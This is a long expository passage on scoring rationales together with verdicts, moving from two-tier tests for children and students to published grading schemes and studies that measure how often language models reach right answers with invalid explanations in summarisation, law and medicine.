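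Requiring explanations or testing only children who are too old could hide the order in which children learn to make two kinds of judgment. Suppose a child can judge identity correctly at five and equivalence at six, but can't explain either until seven. If the experimenter requires explanations, the child fails both tasks until seven and then passes both. An experimenter who tests only eight-year-olds will see them pass both tasks, whether or not they must explain their answers.

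Scoring can't explain every such conflict. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, describe a study that followed children over time and compared conservation with class inclusion. A typical class-inclusion question is whether a bouquet of six roses and four tulips has more roses or more flowers. Thirteen children passed class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same time. Gelman and Baillargeon add that researchers tested the same ability with different tasks, and that it was not always clear whether a task tested it well.

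### Two-tier questions

Science educators wanted to know students' reasons without having to read thousands of written ones, which take a long time to grade and are often too short to show what the student understands. In a two-tier question, a format that spread after work by David Treagust in 1988, students choose an answer from one list and then a reason from another. Test designers base the wrong reasons on interviews with students and earlier research into common misconceptions.

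In an invented example, students must say whether they could see a white cat in a completely dark room. The right answer is no, because there is no light for the cat to reflect. A student who answers no because they think white objects need more light than dark ones has the right answer but a wrong reason.

Pair scoring applies joint scoring to the two choices, while individual scoring gives a point for each correct choice. The table shows the average score of three kinds of student when each question offers two answers and four reasons, assuming that students who guess do so at random.

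| Student | Answer only | Pair scoring | Individual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses both | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Knows the answer, guesses the reason | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Knows both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pair scoring gives a guesser few points, but it also scores a student who knows only the answers close to one who knows nothing. Individual scoring separates these two students more clearly but gives the guesser over a third of the points. It also gives one point for either a right answer with a wrong reason or a wrong answer with a right reason, so a teacher can't tell from the total whether the student got the answer or the reason right.

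In *Is it harder to know or to reason?*, Fulmer, Chu and colleagues (2015) describe the assumptions behind the two rules. With pair scoring, the evaluator assumes that a right answer is meaningful only if the student can also give the reason. With individual scoring, the evaluator accepts that a student can earn credit for the right reason after choosing an answer that doesn't fit it.

### How often the justification falls short

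In *The Justification Effect on Two-Tier Multiple-Choice Exams*, Frank-Bolton, Lawson and colleagues tried a more demanding format in introductory programming courses at Smith College. Each question had three options, and students had to choose the right one and explain why each of the other two was wrong. In autumn 2022 they wrote the explanations themselves, and in spring 2023 they chose them from a list of eight.

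| Exam | Right answers | Right answers with full justification | Share of right answers without full justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022, written | 77.6% | 57.8% | 25.5% |
| Spring 2023, first | 76.7% | 59.1% | 22.8% |
| Spring 2023, second | 69.2% | 51.7% | 25.3% |
| Spring 2023, third | 69.8% | 33.6% | 51.9% |

Frank-Bolton and colleagues average the last column, get 31%, and conclude that about a third of right answers showed a lack of full understanding. The third spring exam raises that average, which is about 25% for the other three exams. By the time of that exam, most students knew they had passed the course, and the researchers think they put in less effort.

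Even this lower figure doesn't measure how often students gave invalid reasons for right answers. The expected justification for the right option was "this is correct", so most of the marks students lost were for failing to explain what was wrong with the other options. A student could know why the right line of code worked and still lose marks by misdiagnosing a faulty one.

Written and multiple-choice justifications gave similar results when students were still trying, with rates of 23% to 26%. Grading the written answers took about five minutes per student, while software graded the multiple-choice answers instantly.

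### Are reasons harder than answers?

Neither pair scoring nor individual scoring allows for the possibility that one tier is harder than the other. To measure this, Fulmer and colleagues used the Rasch model, which places students and questions on a single scale. The further a student's ability is above a question's difficulty, the more likely the student is to get it right:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

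When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%.

They analysed two sets of results. In the first, 2,382 secondary school students in Korea and Singapore answered eight two-tier questions on optics. In the second, 582 undergraduates at a US public university took the Lawson test, which has 12 two-tier questions on scientific reasoning. The formula converts the reported average difficulties into the chance that a student of average ability gets a typical item right.

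| Topic | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optics: how light travels | 74% | 51% |
| Optics: what makes things visible | 54% | 50% |
| Lawson test: controlling variables | 77% | 77% |
| Lawson test: combinations | 54% | 50% |
| Lawson test: probability | 96% | 97% |
| Lawson test: proportions | 36% | 60% |

Fulmer and colleagues conclude that reasons were consistently harder than answers on the optics test, but the difference was large only for questions about how light travels and small for those about visibility. The Lawson test showed no consistent pattern, and reasons were much easier than answers on questions about proportions. Students may find it easier to recognise the right method in a list than to get the right number.

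The number of options could also explain some of these differences. The Rasch model doesn't allow for guessing, so a tier with fewer options will look easier. The two sets of results come from different tests, age groups and countries, so they can't show why the patterns differ. Within each topic, the researchers also set average ability to zero separately for answers and for reasons, so they can't tell whether the answers about light were easier or the students were better at them.

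Students who did well on the answers in a topic also tended to do well on the reasons, with a correlation of 0.72 for how light travels, 0.92 for visibility, and between 0.94 and 0.99 for the four Lawson topics. These are rough estimates because each rests on only a few questions. If they are right, a teacher who only wants to rank students on one of the Lawson topics gains very little from the reason questions, which are more useful for finding out what a particular student has misunderstood.

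In 2018, physics education researchers analyzed Lawson test data from four considerably different populations. They found that explaining an answer correctly is harder than knowing it, although Fulmer and colleagues had seen no such overall pattern on the same test. In their comparison of scoring methods, pair scoring effectively suppressed false positives (credit for students who do not understand) but hid intermediate stages of understanding. Individual scoring captured a middle level but gave credit for guessing, and it did not separate students who knew the result from those who could explain it.

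No single scoring method fitted every population and every kind of question, so the researchers proposed a three-step process for building mixed models, which combine methods to suit a particular test or population. For example, an evaluator might use pair scoring for questions with easily guessed answers and give partial credit where students often learn the result before the reason. The mixed models fitted the Rasch model most reliably, with better-than-average goodness of fit. A good fit means the scores behave like measurements on a single scale, but it does not prove that each student who earned a point understood the question.

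### From students to models

Brainerd's argument for grading answers alone depends on test-takers who understand more than they can explain. It is weaker for language models, which rarely have trouble wording an explanation. The greater risk is that a model guesses the answer and gives a fluent rationale for it.

The table again uses the 100 test-takers of whom 60 understand and another 20 are right by luck. A mistake is either failing someone who understands or passing someone who doesn't. Verdict-only scoring always makes 20 mistakes because it passes the 20 who guessed correctly. The figures are invented, though 10 out of 20 is close to the rate Richards and colleagues found in their hint experiment.

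| Test-takers | Understand but explain badly | Lucky but give a valid reason | Mistakes under joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Older children | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Model that can justify half of its lucky verdicts | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Model that can justify nine in ten | 3 | 18 | 21 |

For the last model, joint scoring measures understanding slightly less well than verdict-only scoring, even though the model can almost always put an explanation into words.

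A student who guesses among four reasons in a two-tier question is right a quarter of the time, but this rate doesn't apply to free text. A model that writes its own rationale has no list to choose from, so graders have to measure how often it produces a valid rationale without understanding. Giving models a list of reasons would make grading easier, but it would test whether they can recognise a good reason, and the results for proportions suggest that this can be easier than finding the answer.

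The need to check a scoring rule on each population probably carries over from children to models. Explanations distinguish among children differently at age five than at age eight, and a rule that separates weak models well may likewise do little to separate strong ones.

Chapman and Lindenberger's approach of testing whether an answer depends on particular facts is also useful for models. In the bridge example, a model might answer that the summary contradicts the source because the summary puts the start of building in August. An evaluator can change August to June in the summary and ask again. If the model still answers that the summary contradicts the source, its verdict did not depend on the month.

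## Criteria in published grading schemes

Graders need written rules for deciding whether a free-text rationale is valid. The published rules differ so much that the same answer can earn full marks under one scheme and none under another. Some schemes have graders count how many of the expected points a rationale makes, others have them check it for false statements, and several require both.

### Counting points

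Camburu and colleagues gave partial credit when they graded e-SNLI explanations. The grader decides how many arguments the label needs (n), counts how many of them the explanation makes (k), and gives a score of k/n. One of their models chose the right label but gave only one of the three arguments for it, arguably the easiest, so its explanation would score 1/3.

FEVER, a fact-checking test from 2018, has an all-or-nothing score. A system labels a claim as supported or refuted and picks out sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. It gets a point only if the label is right and the evidence is complete. If a claim needs two sentences of evidence and the system finds only one, it gets nothing, whereas scoring by the fraction of required sentences found (k/n) would give it half a point.

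*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the Greek bar exam. Legal experts highlighted the few words in each reference answer that a correct answer has to cover. Omitting them lowers the score, but the rules don't specify by how much. Facts, cited articles of law and analysis each get a mark from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. In one case, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and both the assistant and the dermatologist are liable. Suppose an answer names both people but cites the wrong articles, and gets 9 for facts, 3 for articles and 9 for analysis. Its average of 7 suggests a decent answer with small faults, although the legal basis is wrong.

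In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) give 3 points for the final answer to a mathematics problem and up to 7 for the reasoning. Each problem has a list of N necessary steps, and an answer that covers M of them correctly earns 7 × M/N points for reasoning. Graders then deduct up to one point each for wordiness, lack of rigour and the first serious error. If that error is at step k, the deduction is 1 − (k − 1)/N points, so it is larger for earlier errors. The table applies the rule to three invented answers to a five-step problem, before any deduction for rigour or wordiness.

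| Answer | Reasoning | Final answer | First error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with no working | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Right, with the first step wrong and the other four right | 5.6 | 3 | −1 | 7.6 |
| Wrong, with only the last step wrong | 5.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 5.4 |

Joint scoring would reject all three. The points system ranks them, but it scores a right answer whose reasoning starts with a mistake well above a wrong answer whose reasoning is sound until the very end. A reader who sees only "7.6 out of 10" can't tell that the argument is invalid.

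### Looking for errors

In some *LegalBench* tasks (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a model receives a legal rule and a set of facts, and has to state the outcome and explain it. The explanation counts as correct only if it does not misstate the rule or the facts, give the wrong outcome, or make a logical or arithmetic error. A grader with legal training judged each explanation against a guide that lists the inferences each case requires and the common mistakes.

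An explanation can pass this test by saying very little. One task asks whether the common law or the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a US code that covers the sale of goods, governs a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike. Suppose a model repeats the facts, answers "the UCC" and repeats the rule. The explanation contains no error, but it omits the only inference needed, that a bike counts as goods. Guha and colleagues noticed that models often wrote such explanations, so they added a separate mark for analysis, which requires the inferences that lead from the facts to the outcome. An explanation with any error also fails on analysis, so the analysis mark covers both correctness and inference.

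Their results, for three models that are now long out of date, show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Model | Right outcome | Explanation without errors | Without errors and with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude v1.3 | 79.5% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | 58.5% | 44.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second doesn't measure exactly how often a right outcome had a bad explanation, because the first column comes from separate runs in which the models wrote no explanation, and it weights rare and common outcomes equally. The last two columns are easier to compare because they describe the same explanations. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's error-free explanations contained no adequate analysis, compared with 3% or 4% for the other two models. GPT-3.5 is three points behind Claude when explanations are graded only for errors, and 15 points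 behind when they must also contain adequate analysis.

In LegalBench, a wrong outcome fails the explanation as well. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test of practical legal work, grades the argument "independent of the final conclusion". In one of its cases, a couple kept living together after their divorce and later disputed some lottery winnings. One answer earned all 10 points for its conclusion, which included the finding that each of them owned half, but only 10 of 20 for the facts, 24 of 30 for the analysis and 5 of 20 for the statutes, a total of 49 out of 80. The same answer got 76.5 when it was graded without the grading guide.

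*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also labels the final answer and the first error in the reasoning independently, so its labels allow all four combinations of right or wrong verdict and valid or invalid rationale. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), the researchers hid the final answer from the people who classified the reasoning. Graders need to separate the two judgments in one of these ways to find right verdicts with invalid rationales.

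### One summary and five rationales

Laban and colleagues sorted rationales into categories instead of adding up points. They used FactCC, a set of news articles paired with one-sentence summaries. In the part they used, a program had introduced the errors by changing a date, name, number or pronoun, or by negating a sentence, so the researchers knew what kind of fault to expect. An annotator gave each rationale one of five labels:

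- **Entirely correct**: the whole explanation accurately describes a factual error in the summary.
- **Partially correct**: it describes a real error but adds something false or something that has nothing to do with factual consistency.
- **No explanation**: the model gives only its verdict.
- **Unrelated**: the text is about something else or isn't an explanation at all, such as a new summary.
- **Incorrect**: the explanation is invalid and doesn't identify a real error.

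The labels are illustrated with an article about a television baking show moving from the BBC to Channel 4. In the article, the judge Mary Berry announces that she will leave the show out of loyalty to the BBC. The summary says the same but calls Berry "he". Five models correctly judged the summary inconsistent with the article.

| Model | Rationale, in paraphrase | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The summary calls Berry "he" instead of "she". | Entirely correct |
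| Claude v1.3 | The summary is wrong to call Berry "he" and wrong to give loyalty to the BBC as the reason for leaving. | Partially correct |
| Babbage-001 | (Only the word "No") | No explanation |
| LLaMA-13B | The article says that the series returns on Channel 4 this autumn. | Unrelated |
| Alpaca-13B | The article doesn't mention that Berry announced she was leaving. | Incorrect |

Claude's rationale is half right, because the article does give loyalty as Berry's reason. Alpaca's is simply false. The score for the five answers depends on the rule:

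| Rule | Answers that earn credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | All five | 5 of 5 |
| Joint | GPT-4 | 1 of 5 |
| Joint, accepting partially correct rationales | GPT-4 and Claude | 2 of 5 |
| Joint, with half credit for partially correct rationales | GPT-4, and half for Claude | 1.5 of 5 |

LegalBench's test for errors alone would also give a score of 2 of 5, but it would accept a different pair of answers. Claude's rationale fails because it contains a false statement, while Babbage's bare "No" passes because the verdict is right and it states nothing else that could be false. Two evaluators can therefore report the same percentage for the same batch and disagree about which rationales are valid. Adding the requirement for analysis removes Babbage's answer and lowers the score to 1 of 5.

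### Verdicts of fault and verdicts of soundness

All five models in the Berry example labeled the summary inconsistent. Laban and colleagues graded only rationales for this verdict, because a model that finds a summary inconsistent should be able to point to a detail that makes it so. As with the AggreFact summaries, a verdict of "consistent" gives the grader no single detail to look up, because it depends on every detail being right.

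This makes false statements much less useful as a warning sign. Suppose the summary had correctly called Berry "she", and a model judged it consistent because Berry did cite loyalty to the BBC. That statement is true and relevant, and the verdict is right, but the model may not have checked the pronoun and might have given the same verdict if the summary had said "he". When a summary is consistent, any statement that one of its details matches the article is true, so a grader who looks only for false statements will pass almost any such rationale.

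The grader can instead require an explanation to cover every necessary point. For pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, Camburu and colleagues required the explanation to justify every part of the second sentence that did not already appear in the first. For contradictory or neutral pairs, justifying one element was enough. In a sample of 1,000 human-written explanations, the error rate was 19.55% for implication, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. The researchers attribute the higher rate for implication partly to annotators who gave only one of the necessary arguments, since they had an incentive to keep their explanations short.

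Legal rules often require several conditions to be met together. One group of tasks in LegalBench concerns diversity jurisdiction, which lets US federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states if the claim is for more than $75,000. A rationale for "yes, the court has jurisdiction" has to establish both conditions, while a rationale for "no" only has to show that one fails. In a PLawBench case about whether a court should accept a lawsuit, the grading guide awards points for each of the four statutory conditions that a lawsuit has to meet.

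For the corrected Berry summary, a guide could list five details: Berry made an announcement, she was leaving, the show was on Channel 4, her reason was loyalty to the BBC, and she is a woman. A rationale that confirms four would earn 0.8 under the k/n rule. Whether that rationale should count as valid depends on how much the missing detail matters, and here the missing detail is the one the faulty version got wrong. An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no grade should require all five.

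A grading scheme cannot always list everything a valid rationale must contain. *AnomalyJev* (2026) tests explanations of defects in photographed objects, and its top mark of 5 for correctness requires the right verdict, type of defect and location. An undamaged object has no defect to classify or locate. If a model finds no defect, a grader can at most require it to name the parts and features it considered, and a model can easily list parts it has not examined. *AnomalyJev* separately checks whether the explanation points to a concrete visual feature, which at least rules out a general assurance that the object looks fine.

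Graders' own records can also lack a rationale. In *MiraMind* (2025), two psychiatrists compared model-written statements of research findings with their source abstracts and scored each statement from 0 to 2. They had to give a reason for any score below 2 and note whether something should be added, removed, modified or rewritten. They didn't have to explain a 2, so the record doesn't show whether they checked every detail or read the statement quickly and saw nothing wrong. Requiring graders to mark the supporting passage for each point would fix this, but grading would take longer.

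Evaluators should report results for the two kinds of verdict separately, because they call for different tests. Otherwise a model's joint score could rise just because the test included more items on which the right verdict is "consistent" and the rationale is easy to pass.

### Missing, empty and unfinished rationales

Most schemes give a bare verdict no credit for its rationale. Laban and colleagues have a label for a missing explanation, *Thinking Inertia* assigns an empty reasoning text the lowest relevance score, and Guha and colleagues fail it on analysis. The case for refusing credit is that the evaluator asked for a reason and didn't get one. The case for leniency is that a missing rationale misleads nobody. Laban and colleagues suggest that no explanation may be preferable to a plausible but incorrect one. They compare two models that wrote similar proportions of correct explanations.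 One tended to give no explanation when it failed, and the other tended to give a wrong one. Joint scoring treats these failures alike. Refusing credit for both is reasonable if the evaluator also reports how many rationales were missing and how many were false.

Restatements are harder to judge because they look like reasons. Camburu and colleagues gave no credit for explanations that followed a template, such as saying that one whole sentence "implies" the other. A template fits every item with the same label, so a model can fill it in without understanding the case. The researchers listed these templates, used software to find close matches in their collection, and had people rewrite the human-written explanations that matched, about 11% of them. *Thinking Inertia* likewise has a label for reasoning that only paraphrases the question.

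The rule goes wrong when the first sentence already states the second. If the first is "A man in a red hat is singing" and the second is "A man is singing", an explanation can do little more than point out that the first contains the second. Camburu and colleagues noticed that such pairs led people to repeat the sentences. A sensible exception is to accept a restatement if the repeated words are themselves the reason, and to reject it if the reader still has to make the inference. The bike explanation fails this test because the reader has to work out that a bike counts as goods.

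An explanation may stop in mid-sentence because it reached the evaluator's token limit. Guha and colleagues allowed most explanations 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Shi and colleagues raised the limit to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens so that answers would be complete. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* let its AI graders skip reasoning they couldn't read, while the human graders could add a note. Marking a cut-off rationale as invalid penalises the model for a limit that the evaluator chose, but leaving it out favours long-winded models by removing their longest answers from the results. The fairest solution is to run the item again with a higher token limit. If the model still doesn't finish, the grader can judge what it has written.

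### Irrelevant and false statements

In the bridge example, a model might say that the summary contradicts the source and add only that the council approved the bridge in March, which is true but has no bearing on the contradiction. Laban and colleagues would label this explanation unrelated. If the model also gave the right reason, that building starts in June and not August, they would label the explanation partially correct, because they count irrelevant facts against it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not count true but irrelevant statements as errors. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an older scheme for step-by-step reasoning, lists redundant information as a type of error even when it is factual. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has a separate seven-point scale for it.

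The argument for penalizing irrelevant reasons is strongest where graders count how many required details a rationale mentions. A model that mentions every detail of the case will probably include the required ones by accident, and a reader then has to find them among the rest. But a rationale with one decisive reason and one irrelevant remark still supports its verdict. When graders score the verdict and rationale together, an irrelevant reason should fail the rationale only if there is no relevant one. They can score concision separately.

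The schemes differ more sharply when an explanation contains both a false statement and a true one that is sufficient for the verdict. In a LegalBench example, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington in federal court for $34,000. GPT-3.5's verdict, that the court had no jurisdiction, was correct. Its explanation included a sufficient reason, that the amount was too small, but also the false claim that the parties did not meet the citizenship condition "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states". Parties from different states do meet that condition. Guha and colleagues marked the explanation incorrect. It would be partially correct by the standard Laban and colleagues used for summaries, and it would get full credit under the k/n rule because it includes the one argument needed for the verdict.

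Rejecting a partly false rationale protects the reader. If Sophia later found that her losses came to $90,000, the false half of the rationale would imply that she still couldn't go to federal court. But a strict rule penalises long rationales. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, a rationale with two statements has about a 90% chance of being free of errors, and one with ten statements only about 60%. A model could then raise its score by explaining less. Since a valid rationale can't contain false statements, the strict reading is the better default for joint scoring. The more lenient figure is worth reporting beside it, as in the Berry table.

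Graders can mark an explanation incorrect for a false statement that hardly matters to its argument. In another LegalBench case, Ana buys a bike from David's shop while visiting Louisiana. The seat explodes, and she sues him there. Claude v1.3's explanation was that the Louisiana court had jurisdiction over David because he lived in the state and because he had sold her the defective bike there. Guha and colleagues marked this incorrect, and the only fault they gave was that the facts don't mention where David lives. The sale was an argument for jurisdiction that did not depend on where he lived.

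*The Answer Is Not the Argument* is just as strict. Its annotators marked the earliest false statement even if the model later corrected it or it had no effect on the answer. Zheng and colleagues deduct points for a first error only if it affects the main line of reasoning. A strict rule is easier to apply, because the grader doesn't have to work out what would have happened without the slip, and it suits a study that aims to locate errors. But it is too harsh for deciding whether a finished rationale is valid, at least when the model has corrected itself. Someone who writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" has withdrawn the mistake. A grader can judge the rationale without the statements the model has clearly retracted, and record any uncorrected slip as a false statement.

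### Gaps and unexpected routes

Every rationale leaves something out, and how much it can omit depends on its readers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not count a missing derivation as an error in itself. Raters for *AnomalyJev* ignored omitted details when they judged correctness and scored completeness separately. Golovneva and colleagues count a missing step as an error if the reasoning lacks information needed to reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues deduct points for steps that are not covered and for lack of rigour, such as an incomplete list of cases.

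Graders can reasonably excuse a missing step when it is routine, but a missing step can also mean that the model guessed. In the Putnam problem discussed earlier, the model gave the right answer without examining the cases it depended on. A grading guide can list in advance the steps that a rationale must include.

Writing such a guide is difficult. One problem from Zheng and colleagues asks for the highest-scoring way to combine the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching 6 earns a bonus of six. The published solution is (78 / 2 / 13) + (91 − 1) / 30, which scores 14. It gives 14 as the maximum but doesn't show that no other combination scores higher. Under their own rules, a solution loses points if it lacks a proof that it is the best possible, so a strict grader would have to take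 points off the published solution.

A list of steps can also exclude good arguments. Zheng and colleagues allow a model to use different words and write at greater length, but its working must still include the listed assertions. They found that a model grader without the list agreed better with people than one with it. They suspect that people, too, accept sound arguments that depart from the expected steps.

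Shi and colleagues sometimes also require the argument to follow a set order. In a copyright case, the model must establish that an image is a protected work before discussing whether someone copied it illegally. A model that reverses these steps gets no points for its reasoning. The order makes sense because there can be no infringement if the image isn't protected, but a reader could follow the argument either way and reach the same conclusion. In the lottery case, an answer lost points because it challenged a receipt on grounds of fraud, while the guide listed serious misunderstanding as the ground. Graders can't tell from a list of expected points whether the fraud argument could also succeed legally. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legal reasoning seldom has a single correct answer.

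A fixed list of points makes grading quicker and lets evaluators compare models on the same criteria. It is least suitable for the strongest models, which are the most likely to find an argument that is not on the list. The grading guide should therefore present the list as one sufficient argument. If a rationale uses a different argument, the grader has to check that it is sound, which may require more expertise than matching it to a list.

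### Rationales that support the opposite verdict

A model may say that a summary is inconsistent and then explain that every detail matches. *AnomalyJev* has a yes-or-no check for whether the explanation agrees with the stated verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has a scale for contradictions that goes up to 7. An explanation that contradicts the predicted label or the input gets 1 to 3 points, and one that matches the label but isn't fully logical gets 3 to 5.

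There is little reason to accept an invalid rationale, since a reader can't use it to defend the verdict. A possible excuse is that the model used the answer format incorrectly. "No" might mean "no, the summary is not consistent" or "no, I found no inconsistency". If the prompt allows both readings, the software that extracts the verdict may have recorded the wrong one, in which case the error is in the recorded verdict. The grader should establish what the verdict means before comparing it with the rationale.

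The grader also needs to see the case itself to tell which verdict a rationale supports. Camburu and colleagues give the example of the explanation "A woman is a person." It explains why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", but also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park."

### Questions for a grader, in order

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, turn their criteria into yes-or-no questions and stop at the first failure. They begin by asking whether the text states a choice and a reason. If either is missing, they don't class it as an explanation. They then check six qualities, including grammar and conciseness, and only afterwards ask whether the explanation gives evidence. With this order, a wordy explanation fails before anyone looks at its evidence. The format works well for validity if the grader leaves out the questions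 of style:

1. **Did the model finish writing?** If not, run the item again with a higher limit, as Shi and colleagues set theirs to get complete answers.
2. **Does it give a reason?** If not, it belongs under "no explanation" in the scheme of Laban and colleagues.
3. **Does the reason address the question and add something to it?** If not, it is unrelated by the same scheme, or one of the restatements that Camburu and colleagues reject.
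4. **Does it support the verdict that the model gave?** This is the agreement check from *AnomalyJev*.
5. **Do its true statements cover what the verdict needs?** One real fault is enough for a verdict of fault, while a verdict of soundness needs every point in the guide, as Camburu and colleagues require for implication. In legal cases, the analysis mark in LegalBench plays this part. If the rationale takes a route that isn't in the guide, judge whether that route is sound.
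6. **Is everything else it says true?** This is LegalBench's test for errors. A rationale that fails only here is partially correct for Laban and colleagues.

In the Berry example, Babbage's answer fails at question 2 and LLaMA's at question 3. Alpaca's fails at question 5 because the announcement it calls missing is in the article. It passes the earlier questions because a missing announcement would have made the summary inconsistent. Claude's answer fails only at question 6, and GPT-4's passes every question. The strict joint score, which counts only rationales that pass every question, is therefore 1 in 5, or 2 in 5 if the evaluator forgives a failure at question 6. GPT-3.5's answer about Sophia and Ava also fails only at question 6.

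## Regrading right verdicts in text analysis and medicine

Evaluators can measure how often a right verdict comes with an invalid rationale only by having someone read the rationales of answers already marked correct, and few do. The evaluators who do this differ in what they show their graders and which faults they count, and they report invalid rationales for anywhere from about 1% to at least 90% of right verdicts. Newer models have since replaced the models with the highest rates.

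### Explaining what is wrong with a summary

In the largest of these studies, from 2023, Laban and colleagues used 150 news summaries from FactCC, 25 correct and 125 with a planted error. They graded explanations only where a model had correctly flagged an error, so every verdict in the set is right. Two hired annotators sorted more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models under the five labels described earlier. The explanations were shuffled, and the annotators did not know which model had written each one.

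Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) explained the error correctly more than half of the time. Nine of the sixteen models explained it correctly in less than 10% of cases.

Some of the weakest models flagged faulty summaries only slightly more often than sound ones, so they had few real detections to explain. Averaged over all prompts, LLaMA-13B called 12.8% of the faulty summaries and 11.2% of the sound ones inconsistent. If it flagged 11.2% of summaries at random, the formula for lucky guesses implies that about 86% of its right verdicts on faulty summaries were luck.

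That doesn't account for stronger models. OpenAI's DaVinci-003 had a balanced accuracy of 82.3% with the simplest prompts, against 58.7% for MPT-7B-Chat, a small open model. (Balanced accuracy averages the scores on sound and faulty summaries, so chance is 50%.) Yet DaVinci-003 explained only 24% of the errors correctly, barely more than MPT-7B-Chat's 21%.

The models failed in three ways. DaVinci-001, DaVinci-002 and Curie tended to give only a verdict, although the prompt had asked for an explanation. Ada, LLaMA-13B and a model from Cohere mostly wrote something irrelevant, such as a fact that the summary had left out or a new summary. MPT-7B-Chat and Dolly wrote plausible explanations that contained false facts or bad logic. Laban and colleagues rank this last kind of failure as worse than giving no explanation. An editor who gets only a "no" still has to look for the error, but may stop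 looking after reading a plausible false explanation.

Laban and colleagues also compare GPT-3.5 with Claude v1.3. They put GPT-3.5's verdicts 5 to 10 points ahead, yet it wrote almost half as many correct explanations. They conclude that accuracy scores sometimes overlook models that are right for the wrong reasons. Their results for each type of summary, averaged over all prompts, complicate the comparison:

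| | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound summaries accepted | 87.2% | 71.7% |
| Faulty summaries caught | 77.8% | 84.0% |

GPT-3.5 led on verdicts overall because of the sound summaries, for which nobody graded explanations. On the faulty summaries, Claude led on both verdicts and explanations, so the two measures rank the models in the same order when they cover the same summaries. The gap in explanations is still far larger than six points, so most of the difference between the models doesn't show in the verdicts.

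### False health claims that cite real studies

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) used a task where an error can have several explanations, unlike a planted error in a one-sentence summary, which has one obvious explanation. They gave 84 false health claims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B. Each claim cites a real study and misrepresents it, and reviewers for the fact-checking site Health Feedback had already explained what was wrong with it.

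When a model rightly called a claim incorrect, the researchers had GPT-5 divide one of the model's explanations into reasoning paths. A path describes the study, reports its finding, states why the claim doesn't follow from it and names the fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. A path passed if it matched one in the expert's review, or if it was true to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

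| Model | Right verdicts | Paths | Matched the expert | Different but valid | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 158 | 19.0% | 62.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 127 | 10.2% | 70.1% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 84 | 11.9% | 75.0% | 13.1% |

A grader who accepted only the expert's reasons would have rejected 81% to 90% of the paths. Most of those were sound, since 77% to 85% of them passed the other test. This strongly supports treating the expected argument in a grading guide as one of several that can succeed. Of the paths that failed that test, more than half were true to the study but didn't justify the verdict, so a grader looking only for false statements would have accepted them.

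One explanation can contain several paths, so the share of rejected paths can differ from the share of invalid explanations. GPT-5's 29 rejected paths came from a set of at least 63 explanations. A rule that fails any explanation containing a rejected path would fail up to 46% of them if each rejected path was in a different explanation, and far fewer if the rejected paths were concentrated in a few.

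One of the researchers, who knew which model had written each path, checked the paths against the studies. The three tested models then scored relevance and sufficiency, including for their own paths. The researcher also rechecked every path that had failed the first check. Judging by the results, between 12% and 32% of each model's paths passed only on this second look, so the low rejection rates depend heavily on one person's rereading.

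All 84 claims were false, so a model could score well by calling every claim incorrect. GPT-5 called 84.9% of the claims incorrect without the study, but only 74.6% with the full text. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 76.6% to 44.6%. A right verdict on this test is therefore very weak evidence that the model understood the study, and only the rationale can provide stronger evidence.

### Right diagnoses with misread images

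A model can answer a medical question correctly from the text while misreading the accompanying image. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested this with 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to describe the picture, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, graded the three parts with the official answers and explanations in front of them.

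GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions. The physicians managed 77.8% without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could. Behind 35.5% of GPT-4V's right choices, at least one part of the rationale was flawed:

| Part of the rationale | Flawed among right choices |
|---|---|
| Image comprehension | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% |

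The three rates add up to more than 35.5% because some answers had flaws in more than one part. In whole numbers, 60 of the 169 right choices had a flaw, and 46 of those 60 misread the image. Joint scoring would lower GPT-4V's result from 81.6% to 52.7%, well below the physicians' score for answers alone. (Nobody graded the physicians' own reasons, so that comparison favours them.)

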